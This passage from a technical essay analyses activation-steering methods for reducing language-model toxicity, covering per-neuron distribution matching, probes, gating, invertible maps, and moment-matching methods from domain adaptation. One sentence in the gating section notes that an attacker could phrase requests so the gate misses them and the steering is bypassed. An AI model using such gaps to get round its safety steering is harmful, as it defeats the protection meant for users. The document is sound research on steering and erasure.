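Where the method acts affects how later layers can read dependence between neurons. When Rodríguez and colleagues applied Linear-AcT to the outputs of attention blocks, it edited what those blocks added to the residual stream but left the stream's existing contents unchanged. In Qwen models, the normalization layer where they applied LinEAS lies between the stream and the feed-forward block, so the block receives matched activations but the stream is not edited. The block's gates then multiply sums of the matched neurons, which can turn leftover correlations between neurons into differences in means.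 The block adds its output to the stream, where the next layer's attention can use it before LinEAS acts again.

### Testing whether a model uses the dependence

These calculations show what a network can compute with suitable weights, but they don't show that a trained language model does compute it. The best evidence that trained networks use this kind of information comes from images. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) applied the exact quantile map to each pixel value separately, so that images of one class had the same pixel marginals as images of another. A photograph of a Pekinese dog, matched to the goldfish class, still looks like a dog, but its fur is slightly reddish.

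They gave such images to classifiers at different stages of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The edit worked between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, when the classifiers assigned the edited images to the target class more often than the 10% expected by chance. The rate peaked at 512 steps and had often fallen below 10% by the end of training, at 65,536 steps. By then the classifiers had learned to use relations among pixels that the edit did not change.

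This makes it plausible that a language model's later layers also use dependence between neurons, but it isn't direct evidence that they do. A single pixel reveals little about what a picture shows, so an image classifier has to combine pixels. Hidden neurons receive input from earlier layers that have already done much of this combining, and their average activations alone may carry most of the information the later layers use, as the near-tie between Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT suggested.

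A quick first check is to run fresh toxic and non-toxic text through the steered model and record the output of every weight matrix that takes the matched neurons as input. If the distribution of each output hardly differs between the two kinds of text, the weights aren't turning the leftover dependence between neurons into differences in single units at that step. Products in the gates and attention scores need the same check. If differences do appear, later layers may still not use them.

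A causal test has to change the dependence between neurons while keeping every marginal fixed, and check whether the output changes. Belrose and colleagues proposed two criteria for whether a network uses only simple statistics of its input, and both suggest such a test. One is to "delete" the more complicated statistics and see whether performance suffers. For a steered layer, one could shuffle each neuron's activations separately across inputs, which removes the dependence and preserves the marginals exactly. But this also destroys what the activations represent about grammar and topic, so toxicity would probably fall just because the model was writing nonsense.

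The other criterion, "grafting", is more useful here. It gives examples of one class the statistics of another and checks whether the network then treats them as members of that other class. In the Gaussian pair, dividing A + B by 3 and multiplying A − B by 3 in the steered toxic activations would change the correlation from +0.8 to −0.8 and leave both marginals unchanged. If the model then writes less toxic text, with no loss of fluency, the leftover correlation was contributing to the toxicity. The reverse edit, which gives non-toxic activations the toxic correlation, should make the output more toxic. Since any disturbance might change the output somewhat, an edit of the same size to correlations that don't differ between the classes would serve as a control.

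A real layer has too many correlations to graft them all, so the test would have to focus on a few directions, such as those where a probe finds the largest difference. If grafting these has no effect, the model may still use dependence in other directions. A clear effect from grafting both ways, absent in the control, would show that per-neuron matching had left behind something the model uses.

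## Whether the same map is applied to every input

Most of the comparisons so far are between steered toxic activations and unsteered non-toxic ones. That is the right comparison for a method that edits only toxic inputs, but Linear-AcT and LinEAS edit every input. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* describes them as assuming that every input came from the source set. A probe trained on such a model therefore has to distinguish steered toxic activations from steered non-toxic ones, and these can differ as much as they did before steering.

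### One neuron under a shift

Suppose a neuron's activation is Gaussian with variance 1 in both classes, with mean 2 on toxic inputs and 0 on non-toxic ones. The best probe classifies an input as toxic when the activation is above 1, and it classifies 84% of each class correctly. The fitted map subtracts 2 from the activation.

| Edit | Toxic mean | Non-toxic mean | Best probe trained after the edit | Old probe, cutoff still at 1 |
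|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Subtract 2 from toxic inputs only | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Subtract 2 from every input | 0 | −2 | 84% | 58% |

When the method edits every input, the old probe's accuracy falls to 58% because it classifies nearly everything as non-toxic. The two classes are still as far apart as before, so the new probe only needs a cutoff of −1 instead of 1.

The relevant comparison depends on what uses the activations. The later layers learned their weights from ordinary activations, so their response depends on whether the activations for a steered toxic input resemble those for an ordinary non-toxic one. Someone who can collect labeled activations from the steered model can train a new probe, which relies only on the difference between steered toxic and steered non-toxic inputs.

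### Why an invertible map removes nothing

A map T is invertible if the original activation vector can be computed from the steered one. For any probe g on the original activations, a probe that undoes T and then applies g makes the same predictions on the steered activations. Steering with T therefore changes neither the best possible probe accuracy nor the total variation distance between the classes, whatever their marginals and copulas are.

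For a map with one slope and one intercept per neuron, a linear probe is enough. If the steered activation is a′ⱼ = ωⱼaⱼ + βⱼ and every slope ωⱼ is nonzero, then

Σ wⱼaⱼ + b = Σ (wⱼ/ωⱼ)a′ⱼ + (b − Σ wⱼβⱼ/ωⱼ).

The new probe divides each weight by the neuron's slope and adjusts the constant. It produces the same score as the original probe on every input, so its loss and accuracy are also the same. Partial steering at strength λ has slopes 1 − λ + λωⱼ, which are also positive whenever ωⱼ is.

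In practice, a very small slope can make information hard to recover. With a slope of 0.01, a probe needs a weight 100 times larger, which it may not reach if its training penalizes large weights. Rounding can also destroy some of the information. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, neighboring values between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart, so the map 0.01a + 5 gives the same stored result for many different activations. Slopes that small are unlikely unless the target values barely vary.

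The class means also remain different. The map multiplies their difference in neuron j by the slope ωⱼ, so the difference vanishes only if it was already zero or ωⱼ is zero. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes optimal affine steering as removing any linearly available information about the concept. This is true when the map edits only source inputs, but not when an invertible map edits every input.

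*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) studies the map from prompts to hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that if this map is injective, the hidden states at all positions come from exactly one text. GPT-2 meets all the conditions needed for the proof of injectivity. Its activations therefore determine the whole input, toxic or not, and still do after an invertible edit. The edit can change how hard it is to read toxicity from the activations, and for whom.

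### What changes for the later layers

If the next layer computes Wa + b, shifting every activation vector by v gives

W(a + v) + b = Wa + (b + Wv).

Changing the layer's biases and leaving the activations alone would give the same result. Suppose a unit in that layer computes ReLU(a − 1) from the neuron in the table. Before steering, its output is positive on 84% of toxic inputs and 16% of non-toxic ones. Steering lowers these rates to 16% and 0.1%. The unit now responds to toxic text as often as it used to respond to non-toxic text, which may be all a user wants. The accuracy of a probe that uses only this unit's output falls from 84% to 58%, so information can be lost later in the network even though the edit itself removed none.

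*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats the path from a hidden vector to the token scores as approximately linear. Under this approximation, adding the same vector changes each token's score by about the same amount on every input. A vector that lowers an insult's score therefore makes the insult less likely after both toxic and non-toxic prompts, but the gap between its scores on the two prompts stays about the same.

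Singh and colleagues tested both ways of applying a mean shift. They steered GPT-2 large, sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, and averaged the toxicity score of the worst one. Without steering the average was 0.39. Shifting only the hidden vectors judged toxic lowered it to 0.33, and shifting all of them lowered it to 0.28. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 22.6 to 22.7 and 23.7 respectively. So the shift that provably leaves a retrained probe as accurate as before was also the one that reduced toxic output more. (With a map that also matches covariances, editing everything was much more damaging, and perplexity reached 54.)

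A fixed probe is a poor guide to how a change in activations affects behavior, because adding a positive multiple of the probe's own direction always raises its score, whatever the later layers do. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in the outputs of attention heads that identify a concept well but make the model express it less when added.

### Projections

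A single map applied to every input can achieve linear guardedness, but it has to discard some information. For a concept with two classes, *LEACE* proves that an affine map Px + b achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pδ = 0, where δ is the difference between the class means. An invertible matrix sends only the zero vector to zero, so an invertible affine map can't produce linear guardedness that wasn't already there.

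LEACE, the paper's method, satisfies the condition with a projection. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the one direction along which the class means then differ, and undoes the rescaling. Activations that differed only in the removed component become identical, so no later probe can separate them.

A map that treats neurons separately has to discard more than LEACE does. Suppose neurons A and B are independent within each class, each with variance 1, and their means are (2, 1) on toxic inputs and (0, 0) on non-toxic ones. LEACE removes 2A + B and keeps A − 2B, whose mean is zero in both classes. With separate affine maps, P is a diagonal matrix of slopes, so Pδ = 0 only if both slopes are zero. In general, every neuron whose mean differs between the classes would have to become a constant.

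This doesn't make LEACE a better way to reduce toxicity, because it moves both classes to the overall mean along the removed direction instead of to the non-toxic mean.

### Steering only the inputs that look toxic

Singh and colleagues define a steering function as one that changes source inputs and leaves target inputs alone. Applying it requires the true class of every input, which a deployed model doesn't have, so a gate has to predict the class. In their experiments on gender in short biographies, the gate was a small neural network with 96.8% accuracy. For toxicity, they steered a hidden vector when it lay closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. This rule worked better than trained classifiers.

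In the one-neuron example, the nearest-mean gate subtracts 2 whenever the activation is above 1. It misses 16% of toxic inputs and wrongly edits 16% of non-toxic ones. The class means end up at +0.32 and −0.32, so linear guardedness fails, and a new probe with its cutoff at 0 is right 64% of the time. A probe would be right 50% of the time with a perfect gate and 84% with no gate. Some information is lost here because the gated map isn't invertible, so a steered value of 0 may have started as 0 or as 2.

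A gradual gate can preserve all of it. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) replaces each token's vector t with

(1 − h(t))t + h(t)T(t),

where h(t), between 0 and 1, is a logistic regression's estimate that the token comes from toxic text. Each layer has its own gate, fitted to the sentence averages of 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. For the single neuron, the ideal logistic gate is h(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(a−1))), and the steered value is a − 2h(a). Its slope is (1 − 2h(a))², which is positive everywhere except at a = 1, where it is zero. The map therefore keeps all activations in order, and a new probe is still right 84% of the time. With a steeper gate, or a strength above 1, the map folds back on itself and does lose information. DSAS in fact works best at strengths above 1.

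*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate for each neuron to the gate for the whole token. The method fits one Gaussian to the neuron's source activations and another to its target activations, and steers the neuron only if its current value is more likely under the source Gaussian. If the variances are equal, this rule is the same as the cutoff used above, halfway between the means. Another gate permanently excludes neurons that separate the classes too weakly. At a fixed limit on lost ability, the method lowered the toxicity of Gemma-3 4B to 0.48%, compared with 3.52% for DSAS alone and 6.52% without steering. But each neuron's gates depend only on that neuron's marginals, so none of them would open for the Gaussian pair with opposite correlations.

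### Gate errors

A gate can be worth using despite its errors because steering every input can be very destructive. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), adding a gate to the paper's own steering method lowered its steering score from 68.1 to 63.6, but raised the score on a test of unrelated ability from 1.3 to 47.7. Loosening the gate's threshold at first allowed stronger steering on TruthfulQA, but loosening it further began to disturb answers to mathematics problems.

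Steering can also be stronger when it does less collateral damage. On TET prompts, with limits on the loss of fluency and knowledge, LinEAS alone cut Gemma2-2B's toxicity from 18.5% to 6.5%, and LinEAS with DSAS cut it to 2.3%, even though the gates were only 76% to 80% accurate on new comments across the three models tested.

If a gate rarely opens, stronger steering has a limited effect because it can't change the model's behavior on inputs the gate misses. In the same experiments, CAST, an earlier method that decides once per generation whether to steer, lowered Gemma2-2B's toxicity only to 14.1%. Its gate left most inputs unsteered, so the model's behavior on them was unchanged. An attacker who finds a way of phrasing requests that the gate misses can bypass the steering entirely.

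A gate may also fail to select anything useful. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models to spend fewer tokens on doubting themselves. It tests a probe that suspends the steering before doubt that is likely to be productive, and compares this with suspending it at random about equally often. The probe preserved twice as many episodes of productive doubt, but accuracy was 86.8% with the probe and 87.8% with random suspension, and the probe saved fewer tokens. If the training data for DSAS is pure noise, its gate instead outputs about one half for every input, which amounts to ordinary steering at half strength.

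Even a perfect gate wouldn't remove the concept from the system, because the gate is a toxicity detector. It works only if toxicity can still be recovered from the activations it reads, and anyone with access to the running model can record its predictions. This is true even if the edit makes toxic and non-toxic activations indistinguishable after the gate.

### When the edit reveals the label

Editing the classes differently can also make them easier to tell apart. Suppose a neuron is either 0 or 1, and is 1 on 80% of toxic inputs and 30% of non-toxic ones. The best probe has a balanced accuracy of 75%. To equalize the means, a method with access to the true labels subtracts 0.5 from the neuron on toxic inputs. Both means are now 0.3, and the neuron linearly guards toxicity. But the neuron is now −0.5 or 0.5 on toxic inputs and 0 or 1 on non-toxic ones, so its value always identifies the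 class.

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, found that image classifiers exploit differences between the maps applied to each class. Their method, QLEACE, gives each class its own affine map so that all classes have the same mean and covariance matrix. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the original images lie inside a high-dimensional cube. Each class's map turns this cube into a differently slanted box, and a sufficiently flexible network can learn which box an image lies in, and therefore its class.

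Quirke and Belrose measured how hard the edited images were to learn by the area under the curve of validation loss against training set size. On CIFAR-10 with standardized pixels, QLEACE raised this area from 7.1 to 11.4 for a simple feed-forward network, as intended, but lowered it from 5.1 to 1.7 for ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network. In the main experiments, the modern networks at first learned more slowly on QLEACE images than on any others. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited images. They call this backfiring. Simple networks with two or three layers also backfired on another image collection. A variant that applies the same map to every class can't backfire, but it leaves some of the differences in covariance.

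Language models have similar constraints that can reveal when a method changes only some inputs. A ReLU neuron often outputs exactly zero, and subtracting 0.1 only on toxic inputs turns those zeros into -0.1, which a ReLU never outputs. Normalization gives every activation vector the same length, apart from a learned constant for each neuron. If a method then shifts only the toxic vectors, their lengths will generally change, and a probe can compute length from the squared activations.

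The research group EleutherAI had warned of the same effect in a post about a version of LEACE that uses the true labels. EleutherAI recommends that version mainly for frozen models, which can't adapt to the traces left by the edit, and advises against training new networks on the edited data. Ordinary LEACE doesn't carry this risk because it applies the same map to every input, and by the data processing inequality, such a map can't increase the information that activations hold about the label.

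That inequality also applies to a gate that reads only the activations it edits, since the gate and the edit together form one fixed function. The edit can't improve the best unrestricted probe, but it may improve a simpler one, because the gate has already done the difficult classification and the edit marks the result in the activations. A gate that uses an earlier layer, the whole prompt or a human label can add information that the activations didn't contain before the edit.

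## What domain adaptation learned about matching moments

Years before anyone steered a language model by matching its neurons' distributions, researchers were matching them to help classifiers cope with new kinds of data. Suppose a company has kitchen-appliance reviews labeled positive or negative and wants to classify book reviews, for which it has no labels. A network trained on the appliance reviews will make more mistakes on books, partly because the two kinds of review produce different activations. Domain adaptation trains the network to classify the labeled reviews correctly and also to produce similar activations on both kinds. The loss is

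classification loss on the source + λ · distance(source activations, target activations),

where the source is now the labeled data, the target is the unlabeled data, and λ sets how much the match counts.

The usual justification is an upper bound on the classifier's error, which Zellinger, Moser and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks via Moment Alignment*, state as

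target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + disagreement between their labeling rules.

The distance between two domains is the largest difference between them in the average value of any function from a chosen set. The set only needs to contain the functions that describe the classifier's mistakes. Two domains can therefore be close enough for the classifier to transfer even if a probe can easily tell them apart.

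"Marginal" usually has a different meaning in domain adaptation. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), for example, the marginal distribution is the distribution of the features without their labels, and the joint distribution includes the labels. "Marginal alignment" can therefore mean matching the distribution of a layer's whole activation vector, including the dependence between neurons. *Decision Boundary Optimization-Informed Domain Adaptation* (2025) aligns this distribution and also the distribution within each class, using guessed labels for the target. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) aligns features together with labels. If "joint" alignment beats "marginal" alignment in such work, that isn't evidence about dependence between neurons.

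### Central Moment Discrepancy

One method from this field comes very close to per-neuron matching. Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues (2017), in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning*, compare distributions through their central moments, which are averages of products of deviations from the mean. For N neurons with activations between a and b, the central moments of order k are

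E[(X₁ − μ₁)^r₁ ⋯ (X_N − μ_N)^r_N], with r₁ + … + r_N = k.

At order 2 these are all the variances and covariances. If c_k(p) is the list of all central moments of order k under distribution p, the discrepancy is

CMD(p, q) = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖/(b − a) + Σ_{k≥2} ‖c_k(p) − c_k(q)‖/(b − a)^k.

It is zero only if the joint distributions are equal, because two different bounded distributions cannot have all the same moments. The two switches have covariance +1/4 in one class and −1/4 in the other, so the order-2 term is 1/2.

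In their experiments, Zellinger and colleagues simplify this quantity. They keep only the moments of single neurons, stop at order 5, and estimate the averages from samples. In a layer of 50 neurons, this reduces about 3.5 million moments to 250. The simplified discrepancy is exactly zero for the two switches, and Zellinger and colleagues acknowledge that when neurons are dependent, a value of zero doesn't guarantee equal joint distributions, even if every order is included.

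The simplified CMD closely resembles the LinEAS loss, since both compare one neuron at a time, but training with CMD changes the network's weights.

CMD worked well by the standards of 2017. In a test on Amazon reviews, a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons learned from one product category and classified reviews in another. Its average accuracy over 12 pairs of categories was 75.2% without adaptation and 79.8% with CMD. On Office, a collection of object photographs from three sources, CMD raised average accuracy from 75.5% to 79.9%. The best earlier method had reached 76.7%, but with a different network.

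On the Amazon reviews, matching moments only up to order 1 or 2 gave worse accuracy on many tasks, while any limit from 3 to 7 gave nearly the same accuracy. So the shape of a neuron's distribution can matter for transfer. In the comparison of Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT, however, correcting spreads as well as means made almost no difference to toxicity.

### Distances that include dependence

Correlation alignment (CORAL) matches the covariance matrix of the source features, C_S, to that of the target features, C_T. In *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015) point out that giving every feature mean 0 and variance 1 in both domains can leave the correlations different, which may stop a classifier from transferring. CORAL multiplies each source vector by C_S^(−1/2), which removes the source's correlations, and then by C_T^(1/2), which adds the target's.

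CORAL makes the Gaussian pair with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8 identical. In practice, Sun and colleagues add 1 to every variance before computing the matrices, for speed and stability. This lowers the toxic correlation from +0.8 to only about +0.25, rather than to −0.8. Yet accuracy on their object recognition tasks was about the same with and without the added 1, so transfer accuracy is a poor test of whether a match is complete.

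Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned the idea into a training loss. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives it as

‖C_S − C_T‖_F² / (4d²),

where d is the number of neurons. This loss is 0.32 for the Gaussian pair, where the best probe is 79.5% accurate. In the example with a thousand neurons and pairwise correlations of 0.01, it is only 0.000025, although the best probe is still 76% accurate. A tiny loss in a wide layer may therefore leave plenty for a probe to find. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) also acknowledges that CORAL captures only second-order statistics.

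Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect more, depending on its kernel, a function k that measures how similar two vectors are. If X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution and Y and Y′ from the other, then

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)].

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares only means when its kernel is the inner product, and compares means and covariances when the kernel is (1 + x·y)². With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−β‖x − y‖²), MMD is zero only if the joint distributions are equal. But if the kernel is a sum of Gaussian kernels, one for each neuron, MMD detects only differences in the neurons' marginal distributions.

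Even the full Gaussian kernel can miss a difference when there is too little data. In the thousand-neuron example, with β = 1/2000 to suit the typical distance between vectors, MMD² is about 0.00002. With 32 sentences per class, estimates of MMD² typically vary by about 0.001, so the true difference would be too small to detect.

*HoMM* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) instead matches average products of three or four activations. The table shows which differences these methods can detect with unlimited data.

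| Difference between the classes | CMD as computed | CORAL | Third-order HoMM | MMD, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron's mean | yes | no | yes | yes |
| One neuron's skew, with equal mean and variance | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Opposite correlations in the Gaussian pair | no | yes | no | yes |
| Even or odd number of three switches on | no | no | yes | yes |

Third-order HoMM misses the Gaussian pair because the product of any three zero-mean Gaussian activations averages to zero. The fourth-order version detects it.

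Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on the same networks, using handwritten and printed digits and the Office photographs:

| Method | Digits, average accuracy | Office, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| MMD with several kernels | 81.5% | 78.5% |
| CMD | 89.6% | 77.5% |
| CORAL | 94.2% | 78.0% |
| Third-order HoMM | 97.3% | 83.7% |
| Fourth-order HoMM | 96.9% | 85.5% |

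On the digits, CMD achieved most of the possible improvement without comparing neurons with each other, but CORAL did better. On Office, CMD and CORAL were nearly tied, and HoMM did much better than both. This suggests that dependence between neurons can matter for transfer. The evidence is limited, though, because the comparison comes from HoMM's designers and the methods also differ in other ways. For example, CMD uses moments up to order 5, while CORAL stops at order 2.

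Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell again when they matched moments beyond the fourth order, probably because their samples were too small to estimate higher moments. They also report competitive results from matching only 1,000 randomly chosen products. A layer of 180 neurons, the width they used for the Office dataset, has 5.8 million third-order products.

### Separating marginals from dependence

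A single distance between joint distributions can't show whether the marginals or the dependence changed, as in the earlier example where a shifted mean and an added correlation gave the same KL divergence of 1/2. Ma and colleagues therefore use two penalties. One sums the differences between the neurons' marginals. The other, the copula distance, measures how strongly each pair of neurons depends on each other in each domain and takes the difference:

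CD_ij = |H(P_ij, P_i P_j) − H(Q_ij, Q_i Q_j)|.

P_ij is the joint distribution of neurons i and j in one domain, P_i P_j is what that distribution would be if the neurons were independent, and Q denotes the corresponding distributions in the other domain. H can be any of several measures of difference, and the full copula distance is a weighted sum over all pairs. When H is the KL divergence, the mean shift in the example gives a marginal difference of 1/2 and a copula distance of 0, while the added correlation gives a marginal difference of 0 and a copula distance of 1/2. MMD on the joint distribution gives 0.107 for the mean shift and 0.042 for the correlation, so it would penalize the change in dependence less than half as much as the mean shift.

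However, the copula distance compares only the strength of dependence. For two Gaussian neurons with correlation ρ_S in one domain and ρ_T in the other, it is

½ |log(1 − ρ_S²) − log(1 − ρ_T²)|.

This depends only on the squared correlations, so it is zero for the Gaussian pair with +0.8 and −0.8. The pair's marginals also match, so neither penalty detects a difference between the classes. *Minimum Copula Divergence for Robust Estimation* (2025) defines alternatives that are zero only if the two copulas are equal.

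Ma and colleagues tested their method on three real datasets. The first contained customers' monthly credit records, and the task was to predict defaults in one month from the month before. The method had the highest AUROC in six of eight tasks, where it beat the best rival by 0.45 to 1.44 percentage points. For these results, they weighted the marginal penalty 100 times as heavily as the copula distance, although the two penalties use different scales.

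The second dataset contained prices of 22 Hong Kong stocks, with ordinary days as the source and days of sharp market falls as the target. The dependence between stocks clearly changed. When one stock's price was in its lowest 3%, the average chance that another's was also in its lowest 3% rose from 29% on ordinary days to 43% on days of sharp falls. The method's average forecasting error was 1.77%, compared with 1.89% for an MMD method and 3.04% without adaptation. The 0.12-point advantage over MMD was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.21 points.

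The third dataset's task was to predict the quality of red wines from data on white ones, and vice versa. Ma and colleagues tried each penalty separately. The table shows what share of the variance in quality scores the predictions explained at the best weight tested for each penalty.

| Penalty | White to red | Red to white |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 0.067 |
| Copula distance only | 0.145 | 0.070 |
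| Marginals only | 0.181 | 0.158 |
| Both | 0.201 | 0.177 |

Matching the marginals alone gave about 70% of the total gain in one direction and 80% in the other. The copula distance did little by itself but gave some further gain once the marginals matched. These results are consistent with dependence being a secondary problem in this dataset, but the copula distance ignores the sign of a correlation, so it may understate how much dependence matters.

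### Earlier copula methods

In an earlier paper, *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Non-Parametric Copulas*, Lopez-Paz, Hernández-Lobato and Schölkopf (2013) counted how many marginals and how many pairwise copulas had changed between domains. They used a vine, which writes a joint density as a product of marginals and copulas for pairs of variables. To limit computation, they kept only the pairs in the vine's first tree, chosen for their strong dependence. They tested each marginal and copula for a change with MMD, then re-estimated the changed ones from target data. The method doesn't assume a particular form, such as Gaussian, for any copula. It had the lowest prediction error on five of six datasets, including one tie.

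Their counts show that marginals and copulas often change separately. In robot-arm data with 21 variables, an average of 1 marginal and 8 copulas changed. In recordings of spoken letters with 617 variables, 89 marginals and 474 copulas changed. In another dataset, all 100 marginals changed, but only 34 copulas did. None of this data came from a language model, but one could run the same tests on toxic and non-toxic activations to find out how much of the difference between them would remain after per-neuron matching.

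Tran, Rudovic and Pavlovic (2017), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Copula Models*, match marginals first, then correlations. Within each domain, they replace each value with the standard normal value of the same rank, which makes every marginal standard normal. Then they look for a projection in which the two domains' correlations are similar and the features still predict the source labels. If both copulas are Gaussian, the correlations fully determine the dependence between features.

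They tested this on three datasets with the same regression model throughout (lower errors are better):

| Adaptation | Wine quality | Airfoil noise | Parkinson's symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | 0.70 | 1.41 |
| CORAL | 1.04 | 0.96 | 3.52 |
| Tran and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 0.56 | 1.13 |

On two of the three datasets, predictions were worse with CORAL than with no adaptation, so matching covariances doesn't always help. The other method may have done better partly because it uses source labels, which CORAL doesn't.

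More recently, Riasat (2026), in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*, used two Gaussian distributions with opposite correlations to show that a regression slope can change sign while every marginal stays the same. A synthetic dataset can therefore pass every one-variable check and still lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. In tests on generators of synthetic images and gene-expression data, comparing covariances distinguished the generators that preserved dependence from those that discarded it, even where single-variable checks showed little difference.

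### What carries over to steering

The domain adaptation results suggest that matching one-neuron statistics can reduce a network's errors, even though its neurons are dependent on one another. This is encouraging if the goal is only to make toxic output rarer. It also seems reasonable to match marginals first when data is scarce, given the wine results and because higher moments are hard to estimate.

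The same one-neuron loss may achieve less in steering than in domain adaptation, because a steered language model keeps its original weights and its later layers can't adjust to the edited activations. In domain adaptation, training with CMD can change the features that reach the matched layer, and the output layer learns to work with them.

The theory also offers only limited reassurance about per-neuron matching. Zellinger (2020), in *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation*, describes agreement in finitely many moments as a weak form of similarity and proves conditions under which it still leads to low error. One condition is that each distribution has high entropy, meaning roughly that it is almost as spread out as its moments allow. If each moment involves only one neuron, the distribution with the highest entropy has independent neurons, because dependence lowers entropy. The condition would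 therefore nearly rule out the dependence that per-neuron matching ignores.

These accuracy figures don't measure whether a network has lost information about which domain an input came from. A sentiment classifier can work on book reviews even if its activations still reveal that they are about books. To test for removal, one would freeze the adapted network and train a new probe to predict the product category from the matched layer. The probe should be able to use interactions between neurons, since CMD leaves the dependence between neurons unmatched and a sum of one-neuron functions would miss it.

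## Methods that match covariances or whole distributions

Some steering and erasure methods are designed to match the dependence between neurons as well as each neuron's marginal distribution. The simplest use a single matrix to correct correlations, while the most ambitious train a network to make the edited activations independent of the concept.

### Matching means and covariances

Singh and colleagues derived the affine map that gives source activations the target's means and covariances while moving them as little as possible in average squared distance. They call it MiMiC, for Minimally Modified Counterfactuals. If the source has mean μ_S and covariance matrix Σ_S, and the target has μ_T and Σ_T, the map is

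T(h) = μ_T + W(h − μ_S),

W = Σ_S^(−1/2) (Σ_S^(1/2) Σ_T Σ_S^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_S^(−1/2).

When both distributions are Gaussian, this map is the optimal transport map between them and makes the joint distributions identical. For other distributions, it guarantees only that the means and covariances match. If the neurons are uncorrelated in both classes, W multiplies each neuron by the ratio of its two standard deviations, which is per-neuron matching.

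In the Gaussian pair, where per-neuron matching changes nothing, MiMiC divides A + B by 3 and multiplies A − B by 3, which turns the toxic correlation of +0.8 into the non-toxic −0.8. For the neurons themselves this means

A′ = (5/3)A − (4/3)B and B′ = (5/3)B − (4/3)A.

Each new activation depends on both old ones, which is impossible with a per-neuron map. If the method edits only toxic inputs, the best probe's accuracy falls from 79.5% to 50%. Reversing the sign of A also makes the classes identical, but its average squared movement is 4, compared with 1.6 for this method.

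Singh and colleagues tested the map on short online biographies. They used it to make a language model's vectors for men's biographies resemble those for women's, then trained a logistic regression on the result to predict which of 28 professions each person had. The true-positive-rate gap for a profession is the difference between the share of its men and the share of its women whom the classifier labels correctly. The table gives the root mean square of this gap over all professions.

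| Model | Gap, unedited | Gap, means matched | Gap, MiMiC | Accuracy, means matched | Accuracy, MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 79.7% | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 79.7% | 78.3% |

Covariances can matter even though the classifier is linear, because the gap depends on how often a class has the highest score, which is affected by the spread of the scores as well as their average. MiMiC also removed the clustering by gender. Afterward, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbors shared its gender, as expected by chance.

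Singh and colleagues also used Llama-2 to classify the sentiment of tweets in two dialects of American English, and varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated. In these tests, however, matching the means alone reduced the gap between dialects about as much as MiMiC did.

To reduce toxicity, they steered the last hidden vector of GPT-2 large. Mean matching lowered the share of toxic continuations from 25% to 16% and raised the perplexity of the generated text from 24.7 to 28.0. MiMiC lowered the toxic share to 9% and raised perplexity to 30.7. These models are old, with BERT dating from 2018, GPT-2 from 2019 and Llama-2 from 2023.

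Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, repeated the toxicity comparison on the more recent Qwen2.5-7B. They adjusted each method's strength so that the continuations stayed about equally close in topic to the prompts. The average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.095 with mean matching and to 0.078 with MiMiC. Adding a fixed steering vector lowered it slightly further, to 0.076. Perplexity was between 3.7 and 4.0 for all three. At higher strengths, MiMiC reduced toxicity more than the fixed vector, but its perplexity was also higher.

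Simai and colleagues also found a case where MiMiC did worse than mean matching. They trained a profession classifier on unedited biographies and kept it fixed while they edited the vectors. For BERT, mean matching gave a true-positive-rate gap of 0.109 and an accuracy of 78.2%, while MiMiC gave a gap of 0.154 and an accuracy of 74.0%. Mean matching also did better for Llama and DeepSeek models. This test is closer to steering than the original one, because a steered model's later layers are fixed too. Matching covariances may have moved directions that the fixed classifier relied on.

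### What second moments miss

The three switches from earlier show what a perfect match of covariances can leave behind. If we write +1 for on and −1 for off, the product of the three values is −1 on every toxic sentence and +1 on every non-toxic one. The four equally likely patterns in each class are:

| Toxic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | +1, −1, −1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | −1, +1, −1 |
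| −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 |

In both classes, any two of the three positions take each of the four combinations exactly once. Every pair of units therefore has the same joint distribution in both classes, so W is the identity matrix and MiMiC leaves the activations unchanged.

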